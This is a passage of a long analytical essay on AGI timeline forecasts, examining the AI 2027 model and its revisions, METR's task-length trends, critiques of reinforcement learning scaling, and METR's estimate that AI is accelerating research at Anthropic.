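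Titotal declined to offer a rival model, arguing that precise yearly forecasts would only make people overconfident, and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland agrees with the recommendation but finds it hard to apply without rough probabilities. Someone who spreads the probability of AGI evenly over the next thousand years is extremely uncertain, and so is someone who gives a little weight to AI company staff who expect it soon, but these views call for very different plans.

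In the comments on titotal's post, one person asked which less shoddy model people should use instead. Another replied that a bad model can be worse than none, and gave two examples from economics. Paul Samuelson predicted that the Soviet economy would overtake America's, and a well-known paper on government debt helped justify austerity in Europe before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it.

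The debt paper shows what can go wrong when people trust a calculation before anybody has checked it, and why publishing the working matters. Because Lifland and Jurkovic released their code, titotal could find a nine-month error within eleven weeks, which would have been impossible if they had offered only a hunch. To that extent the defence succeeds, because publishing the model improved both the debate and their next model.

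However, one alternative to this model is to extend METR's trend at several plausible rates and report the spread, as titotal did with six curves. That approach is just as transparent, leaves less room for bugs, and makes it obvious that the answer depends on which curve one believes. A commenter similarly proposed using a wide range of models for important decisions and giving this one very little weight.

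Lifland's intuitive forecast in April 2025 was 2030, later than either method's median. After the authors addressed criticisms from titotal and Peter Johnson, the first method's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. A similar update in May 2025 had already moved the second method's median to March 2030. Lifland's unexplained adjustment was therefore closer to the corrected medians than the original model was. This supports the authors' claim that modelling and intuition work better together than modelling alone, but it doesn't help readers who saw only the model.

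Nearly all the large corrections moved the date later, possibly because people look harder for mistakes when a result surprises them, and a date near 2027 didn't surprise a team that had spent a year writing a story set then. But Lifland said in the same document that he distrusted the early date, which counts against this explanation.

The charge of false rigour is mainly about presentation. Titotal thinks *AI 2027* spread so widely because it attached serious-looking research to a gripping story, and has seen people base life decisions on it. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that on their front page they call forecasting superhuman AI in 2027 "an impossible task" and compare it to forecasting a world war. They add that the story went viral, not the timelines model.

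Both points are fair, but the timelines forecast itself had no prominent warning that it relied on intuition until December 2025. The authors thought that people familiar with AGI forecasting would know it involves guesswork. Almost a million people visited the website in its first few weeks, though, and most of them can't have been familiar with the field.

The corrections reduced the first method's probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland said that anyone who accepted his other choices should put it above 10%, even if they were sure that doublings won't get faster by themselves. These probabilities are high enough to make 2027 worth preparing for, which is all the authors say they wanted to establish. But they are weak support for expecting a superhuman coder by then, because the difference between 10% and 30% comes largely from the possibility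 of this kind of speedup, which the data could neither confirm nor rule out.

### Later dates, then earlier ones

In December 2025 the authors replaced the model with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which follows progress in three stages: AI first automates coding, then automates the judgement needed to choose and interpret experiments, and finally improves itself without human researchers. Its first milestone is the *automated coder*, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. This is a somewhat lower bar than the superhuman coder.

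With the authors' central inputs, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, three to five years later than the old first method. The smaller figure is the gap from the old curve with steady doubling and the larger is the gap from the one with faster doublings. The authors traced the five years to four causes:

- **Less help from AI before it automates coding (two years).** The old model assumed that if AI doubled researchers' output for good, progress would double for good. In reality ideas get harder to find. The speed-up bug also contributed.
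- **New values for the inputs (one year).** Most of these concern how quickly time horizons grow.
- **Slower growth in computing power and staff (one year).**
- **Experiments (one year).** The old model counted researchers' labour but ignored the computing power they need to test ideas.

The authors say that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did. They deserve credit for explaining the revision in unusual detail, but their explanation makes the original forecast look worse. Diminishing returns to research were known before late 2025, since Davidson's 2023 model already included them.

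The shape of the curve still mattered as much as before. With Kokotajlo's inputs, replacing the accelerating curve with steady doubling delayed the predicted arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Steady doubling every four months, the faster recent rate, moved it up to 2030. The model conflicted with Kokotajlo's sense that coding automation was less than five years away. He decided his intuition was probably wrong and lengthened his timeline.

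Within months, the forecast dates were moving later. The first row below is for the superhuman coder and the others are for the automated coder, an earlier milestone, so the delay during 2025 was larger than it looks.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
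| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

New evidence played a bigger part in the April 2026 revision. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites new measurements from METR and the success of AI coding tools. Based on the measurements, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change removes 1.6 doublings, so it accounts for at most about six months of the 18-month shift in his median. Lowering the threshold may have been a sensible response to the model's abilities, but it shows how freely he could change it.

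By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead themselves said that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says it isn't clear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about the shape of the curve, which titotal had criticised at length.

They added two methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other, their favourite, extrapolates *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In its simplest form, the uplift method assumes that the excess of uplift over 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the automated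 coder in May 2028.

Anyone can check that calculation in a minute, which is a great improvement on the 2025 simulation. It is also easy to see that the date depends heavily on the estimate of current uplift. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 would move the date to spring 2030, while the figure of 4 from a survey of Anthropic's staff would move it to September 2027.

Kokotajlo found it striking that methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue "independently" led to about the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three himself, and all three feed into the same underlying model.

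In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been "subconsciously biased" towards confirming their existing views when they chose inputs. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland saw the result of the simple uplift calculation before he finalized his inputs.

The same update clears up an ambiguity in the earlier forecasts. The authors had never agreed on whether to predict what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down, so their individual forecasts rested on different assumptions. Since August they have based their dates on AI developing as fast as is technically possible. A reader who expects regulation or a pause should therefore expect later dates than theirs.

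In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast earlier again, towards an intelligence explosion in 2027. The model had left much room for disagreement. In August, Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the automated coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

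## Extending trend lines: effective compute and task length

Kokotajlo and Lifland could disagree so widely partly because their model adds many assumptions to a short series of measurements. Forecasters can avoid most of those assumptions by drawing a line through past progress and extending it. Two such trend lines have been especially influential, one for effective compute and one for the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

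### From computing power to school years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He argued that accepting this claim required only believing in straight lines on a graph.

Aschenbrenner counted progress in orders of magnitude, each a tenfold increase. He estimated that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. Most of the growth came from bigger training runs and the rest from better algorithms. He expected both to keep adding about half an order of magnitude a year each, so effective compute would grow about tenfold a year. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his word for removing handicaps such as a chatbot's inability to use a computer.

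To turn this into a forecast of ability, he compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He expected four more years of growth to bring another jump about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and he thought this would take models to the level of an AI researcher.

But this scale of ability has no unit. Effective compute is a number of operations, but nobody can check whether the distance from a preschooler to a high-school student equals the distance from a high-school student to a researcher. The labels also depend on which abilities are tested, since GPT-4 did well on professional exams and failed some puzzles that children can solve. Somebody could have labelled the same three models toddler, preschooler and ten-year-old, extended the same line, and forecast a bright teenager for 2027. The forecast depends on the comparison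 with people, which Aschenbrenner admitted was highly imperfect.

Aschenbrenner's predictions about inputs have done well. His figure for the growth of effective compute, tenfold a year, is very close to Alexander's 10.7-fold. He also expected large gains from letting models think for much longer before answering, and OpenAI released its first model of that kind three months later. He calculated that if OpenAI's revenue kept doubling every six months, it would reach $10 billion a year by late 2024 or early 2025. In June 2025, OpenAI announced that it had reached that figure.

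The predictions about ability are harder to score. Aschenbrenner wrote that AI would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. In mathematics, it has gone far beyond that. But *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI systems on Epoch AI's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the best two averaged 65% on the marking scheme. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including the two strongest available, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. Whether AI has outpaced graduates depends on the test, and the chart doesn't specify one.

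Aschenbrenner's main prediction, an AI researcher by 2027, is still open. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its target for a full automated researcher is March 2028. That is close to Aschenbrenner's date, which should trouble critics who dismissed his essay as fantasy. But it doesn't repair his argument, because the chart was also consistent with an AI at the level of a bright teenager.

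### Measuring tasks in human time

METR's time horizons provide the unit that Aschenbrenner's chart lacked. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains it.

METR's researchers choose tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, comes with clear instructions and has a result that a computer can score. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

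An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*. One way of writing it is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is *h* divided by 4^(1/*b*).

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. These figures imply that *b* is about 0.8. The curve then gives GPT-5 a 27% chance on an eight-hour task, 94% on a five-minute task, and 99% on a task of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

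The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a task takes people, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. The horizon also doesn't imply a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The human completion times are a weak point. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a plausible systematic error in the times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that changes all task times by the same factor raises or lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length would change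 the slope. For example, if METR's strongest professionals did the hardest tasks, long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and true growth would be faster than METR reports.

### From seven months to less than four

Kwa, West and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January and recalculated the trend. The estimated doubling times, in days, were:

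| Trend measured since | Original tasks | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The same data therefore support growth of nearly fourfold a year or seventeenfold a year, depending on where the line begins. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. Under the new task set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed.

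Part of the recent speed-up may come from measuring progress by task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed most of this easier range between GPT-4o (May 2024, with a horizon of about 6 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025, about an hour).

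This can't be the whole explanation. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. It doubled every 3.7 months on average, and the whole rise was above the easy stretch.

By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Version 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026. Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). METR soon added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

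In November METR released a new set with much longer tasks in its update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. If a week means 40 hours, this matches Cotra's 80th-percentile forecast for the end of the year.

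Extending the line from 40 hours in November 2026 gives these dates:

| 50% horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (170 hours) | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | mid-2028 | early 2030 |
| Ten working years | mid-2029 | early 2032 |

### Four steps from the graph to AGI

None of those dates is a forecast of AGI. To get one, a forecaster has to accept an argument with four premises:

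1. Task lengths will keep growing at something like the recent rate.
2. AI that can do METR's long tasks can do real work of the same length.
3. AI that can do long enough tasks can do AI research as a whole.
4. Success in software and AI research will spread to all other cognitive work.

A forecaster who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it, would give the whole argument 41%. (AGI might still arrive by another route.)

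The evidence for continued growth is the strongest of the four. The trend has lasted seven years, through several changes in how companies train models. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity in a finite time, like the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, because growth has shown no sign of slowing. But the first half of an S-curve looks exponential, and METR notes that tiny differences in such data can imply very different ceilings. The graph therefore can't be used to predict when growth will slow.

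The tasks' resemblance to real work is much more doubtful. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, which tends to involve other people and goals that can't be scored automatically. It bases task lengths on the times of people new to the project, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could. METR has also found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

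OpenAI's internal figures offer a direct comparison. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimates of how often agents completed research tasks without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A model with a 50% horizon of a working week should score far above 46% on such short tasks. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, uses figures like these to argue that METR's trend line misleads people about what AI can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he estimates that 80% horizons based on METR's data are 33 times those inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google, and finds that the gap has been growing.

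Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's four percentages gives more mixed results. If the tasks in each band are typically near its geometric midpoint, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. It doubled every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two bands are very little data for fitting a curve, but the October figure for the 80% horizon is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's numbers imply.

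One explanation might be that some tasks fail for reasons unrelated to length. If a quarter of OpenAI's tasks needed somebody's permission, or tested an idea that could never work, no agent could succeed on 80% of tasks of any length. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his argument. To settle this, OpenAI would have to measure how often its researchers complete the same tasks. Until it does, the 50% figures are the better guide to the trend, though the 80% figures are a good reason not to expect companies to leave agents unsupervised soon.

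The third premise treats research as a series of long tasks, but researchers also decide which tasks are worth doing. METR's November update included work that depends on judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two examples. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR, and METR's researchers found none of them clearly useful. In the other, AI systems graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. OpenAI also relies on people to set priorities and choose which results to pursue.

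Task length is a poor guide to difficulty even within an AI company. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Supporters of the third premise can reply that AI may speed up research enormously before it has good research taste, since people can supply that. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives this reply some support, but the premise claims more than faster research under human direction.

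METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from different levels, and expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizon was a thousandth of software's would be ten doublings behind, or three years at 3.6 months per doubling and almost six years at seven months. AGI has to cover such fields too, so its date depends on the slowest important ones, while METR's headline figure comes from some of the fastest. The usual answer is that automated researchers would quickly fix the remaining weaknesses. That may be right, but it makes the premise that progress will spread to other fields depend heavily on the previous premise.

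### Forecasts of a slowdown

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord disputed the first premise in a series of essays in 2025. He focused on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Much of the recent progress had come from this method, and in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) Ord argued that companies would soon be unable to afford much more of it.

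Part of his argument is arithmetic. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computing power as the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, making it ten times bigger raises the total by only 9%. Once the two stages use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. By July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was already using about equal amounts for the two stages of its Grok 4 model.

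Ord also considered how much improvement the money buys. From charts that OpenAI had published for its o1 model, he calculated that the compute used for reinforcement learning had to grow 10,000-fold to match the improvement from giving a model 100 times as long to work out an answer. Matching the jump from one GPT generation to the next would take about a millionfold increase. He concluded that reinforcement learning was close to its practical limit as a source of progress.

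Ord's argument failed as a forecast of what AI would be able to do in 2026. A year after he wrote, task lengths were still doubling every three to four months, and the best measured horizon has grown from under five hours to about a working week. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, even names reinforcement learning as one reason progress has been faster than expected.

The cost arithmetic was correct, so the weak part was probably the rate of return. Ord took it from one company's charts for one early model and assumed that researchers wouldn't find much better ways to use reinforcement learning. Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress had a similar weakness.

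Ord may still be right that progress is getting expensive. METR's graph shows how long a task AI can complete but not what the AI costs to train or run, so a company could stay on the trend line by spending ever more. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day. That figure depends on both how much they use the agents and the price of each task. A fair test of Ord's view would track the cost of completing tasks of a fixed length at a fixed success rate, and the cost of training models that can complete them.

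Optimists made the opposite error over the same period. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably compelling arguments that bigger reinforcement learning runs would produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Greenblatt revised his view of the likely pace of progress, shortly before the models of late 2025 and early 2026 made up much of the difference.

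A forecast of a slowdown is also an extrapolation, though people often treat it as the cautious default. Ord extended a cost curve just as METR's readers extend a capability curve, so the same questions apply to his inputs: how many data points there were, whether the curve would have predicted earlier progress, and what would keep it from changing. It is true that exponential growth can't last forever, but that was equally true in every year since 2019, so it doesn't help predict when growth will slow.

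Sceptics have a better argument in the limit on spending, which forecasters can calculate. Aschenbrenner thought that AGI would probably come by the early 2030s or else take much longer, because spending can't keep growing at its current rate. If the cost of a training run starts at $1 billion and triples every year, it will exceed $1 trillion within seven years. But if computing power stopped growing tomorrow, algorithms kept improving at the same rate, and horizons followed effective compute, horizons would still double about every seven months instead of every 3.6. The working-year horizon would then move from mid-2028 to early 2030. That delay is less than two years, so sceptics who expect AGI after 2040 need to show either that progress will come much closer to stopping or that one of the other three premises is false.

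## Measuring whether AI speeds up AI research

If spending on computing power reaches a limit, faster research could still keep progress going. The forecasts that predict AGI soonest assume that AI will do more and more of that research, so it matters how much AI speeds it up today. Researchers' own estimates of the speedup are unreliable.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

In the first half of 2025, METR ran the best-known experiment, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. For those tasks, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude models.

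The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

This measurement of AI tools is now out of date, since the models of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. But the programmers' misjudgment of their own speed is still relevant, because much of the later evidence on uplift comes from people's own estimates.

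In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. This time AI cut the returning programmers' time by 18% and the newcomers' by 4%, though both confidence intervals included a 9% increase. METR considers the figures unreliable because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some wouldn't join a study that required them to do half their work without it, especially as METR now paid $50 an hour instead of $150. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

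Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. AI saves the programmer 20% of their time overall, but if they leave those four tasks out of the experiment, the measured benefit will be zero. METR thinks the true speed-up was larger than its estimate for this reason, but it can't tell from its data how much larger. Some programmers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

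### Counting code

Even a perfectly accurate measurement of how long tasks take wouldn't show that the extra work was worth doing. In METR's second trial, some programmers said the quality of their finished work, or the number of tests they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI.

The same problem affects figures from the AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, but adds that this almost certainly overstates how much more productive they had become.

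Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate from the eightfold figure how much AI speeds up research, though others at METR disagree with the result. Kwa reasons that if engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each line of code still needs as much of that work as before, then even instantaneous coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise means that one of these assumptions is wrong. AI may have sped up the other work too, or engineers may be putting less thought into their code. A commenter on Kwa's post described something like the second possibility, saying that AI lets them test more product ideas but they find good ones about as often as before.

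In a survey published in May, METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed (how much less time tasks take) and value (how much more useful work people get done). The speed figure can be too high if people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with.

Anthropic had already relied on a survey of its own staff in February, when it argued that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the survey to be weak evidence, because the sample was small and people answer such questions badly. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, partly because of its own tests of the model, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate.

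### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic measured how quickly the company's models were improving, since better models are the output that matters for an AI company. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for models that Anthropic had never released, but didn't ask to try those models. Anthropic didn't pay METR but let it use Claude for free, mainly to analyse data.

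The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Until October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's best models rose by about 15 points a year. Since then they have risen by about 29 points a year, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article citing METR's chart. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models' scores alone fit a different explanation, in which progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then returned to its old pace. That explanation is hard to defend when the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

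The size of the acceleration is much less certain than its existence:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

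The alternatives differ so much because the index has no natural unit. Whether a ten-point gain this year is as big an advance as a ten-point gain last year depends on how one assumes difficulty varies across tasks. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that most of the assumptions METR tried fit the data about equally well, and that the confidence interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow for a stretch before late 2025, which could make the later pace look more impressive. METR says the lower figure in the third row may arise because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

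Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out that condition when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

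METR then estimated how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, though Anthropic redacted the evidence for this. It thought other factors had probably contributed a lot in late 2025, when the acceleration began. For October 2026, it guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but stressed how uncertain this was. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

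AI was mostly helping people do research rather than doing it alone. One researcher recalled that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but now they tried far more ideas. METR found that AI couldn't yet make very significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs that this might come soon.

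Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, measurements from intermediate stages of development, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. Partway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between improving its models and making them safe.

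### Why a doubled pace implies much faster researchers

Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence, set out the reasoning the next day in a three-step calculation (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

First, if algorithms normally contribute half of all AI progress, as *AI 2027* assumes, and training runs keep growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

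Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model that gives both equal importance, the pace of algorithmic progress is

√(researchers' speed × computing power for experiments).

Researchers have to work four to nine times as fast to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast with no extra experiments. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes ever more research. Cotra roughly estimates that researchers today would have to work about ten times as fast.

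This is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in informal Slack polls, where they used emoji to indicate how much the best internal model sped up their own work. The average in October was about 12 times. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people in its own trial had been wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower. The match between 10 and 12 therefore only weakly supports Cotra's calculation.

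### A new forecast within five days

Lifland and colleagues published their new forecast on 10 November. They calculated from METR's estimates that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. METR's 1.9 is 0.9 above the old pace, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7. METR's other figures give very different answers:

| Overall pace | If AI deserves half the credit | If AI deserves 80% |
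|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 times | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 times | 2.00 | 2.60 |

Lifland and colleagues compared the 1.7 with their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that Anthropic was five months ahead of it. They forecast when AI will reach the level of a *superhuman AI researcher*, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave even odds that this would happen before 2029. All of them now think it will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

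They used six methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
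| Davidson's simple model of AI software improving itself | some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

These dates agree well, but the methods behind them share much of their evidence. Most of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff have reported about themselves. If the acceleration at Anthropic is smaller than it appears, or if AI accounts for less of it, most of the dates should be later.

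The last method needs particular care. In August, fewer than 4% of the AI Futures Model's simulations based on Kokotajlo's assumptions had AI speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. The forecasters kept only the simulations that fit METR's estimate. In a typical remaining simulation, AI already had the research judgment of a median human researcher by September, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI couldn't yet contribute much by itself to the most important parts of training. When the forecasters also required that AI had sped up progress by 1.2 times in May, the predicted dates moved later, because the slower growth this implied excluded some of the most explosive simulations.

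Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake that made their model miss this outcome but reached no firm conclusion. They were open about that and about having published in a hurry.

### Tadepalli's reply

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings. Two weeks later, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) had become much less comfortable with that position.

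One of Tadepalli's objections is that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power Anthropic uses for training, but didn't publicly rule out faster growth in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. He thinks such growth is very likely, because a company whose researchers get more productive has good reason to give them more experiments to run. In a model he borrows from Greenblatt, twice the expected compute for experiments makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no change in how much AI helps. In Cotra's formula, that extra compute halves the speed-up that researchers need, from 9 times to 4.5.

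If AI's help was the reason for buying more experiments, AI deserves part of the credit for the past year's progress. But a forecast has to separate AI's help from the extra compute, because Anthropic can't keep increasing its experimental compute faster than the trend forever. Tadepalli's objection is therefore serious, and Anthropic could answer it with a single number.

He also doubts that researchers are anywhere near ten times as fast. His earlier explainer used a figure of seven, but he now calculates that if that were right, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its compute for experiments, than give up its best AI. He suspects that its researchers would reject both trades. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute to keep the latest AI. By Tadepalli's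 calculation, this implies that AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%.

The headcount figures follow if doubling each person's speed is worth as much as having four times as many people. A sevenfold speed-up is then worth 49 times the staff, so the company would need only 2% of its researchers to match its original output. Offsetting the loss of 40% of the staff would take a 1.29-fold speed-up, because the company would need 1.67 times its remaining staff to return to its original size, and the square root of 1.67 is 1.29.

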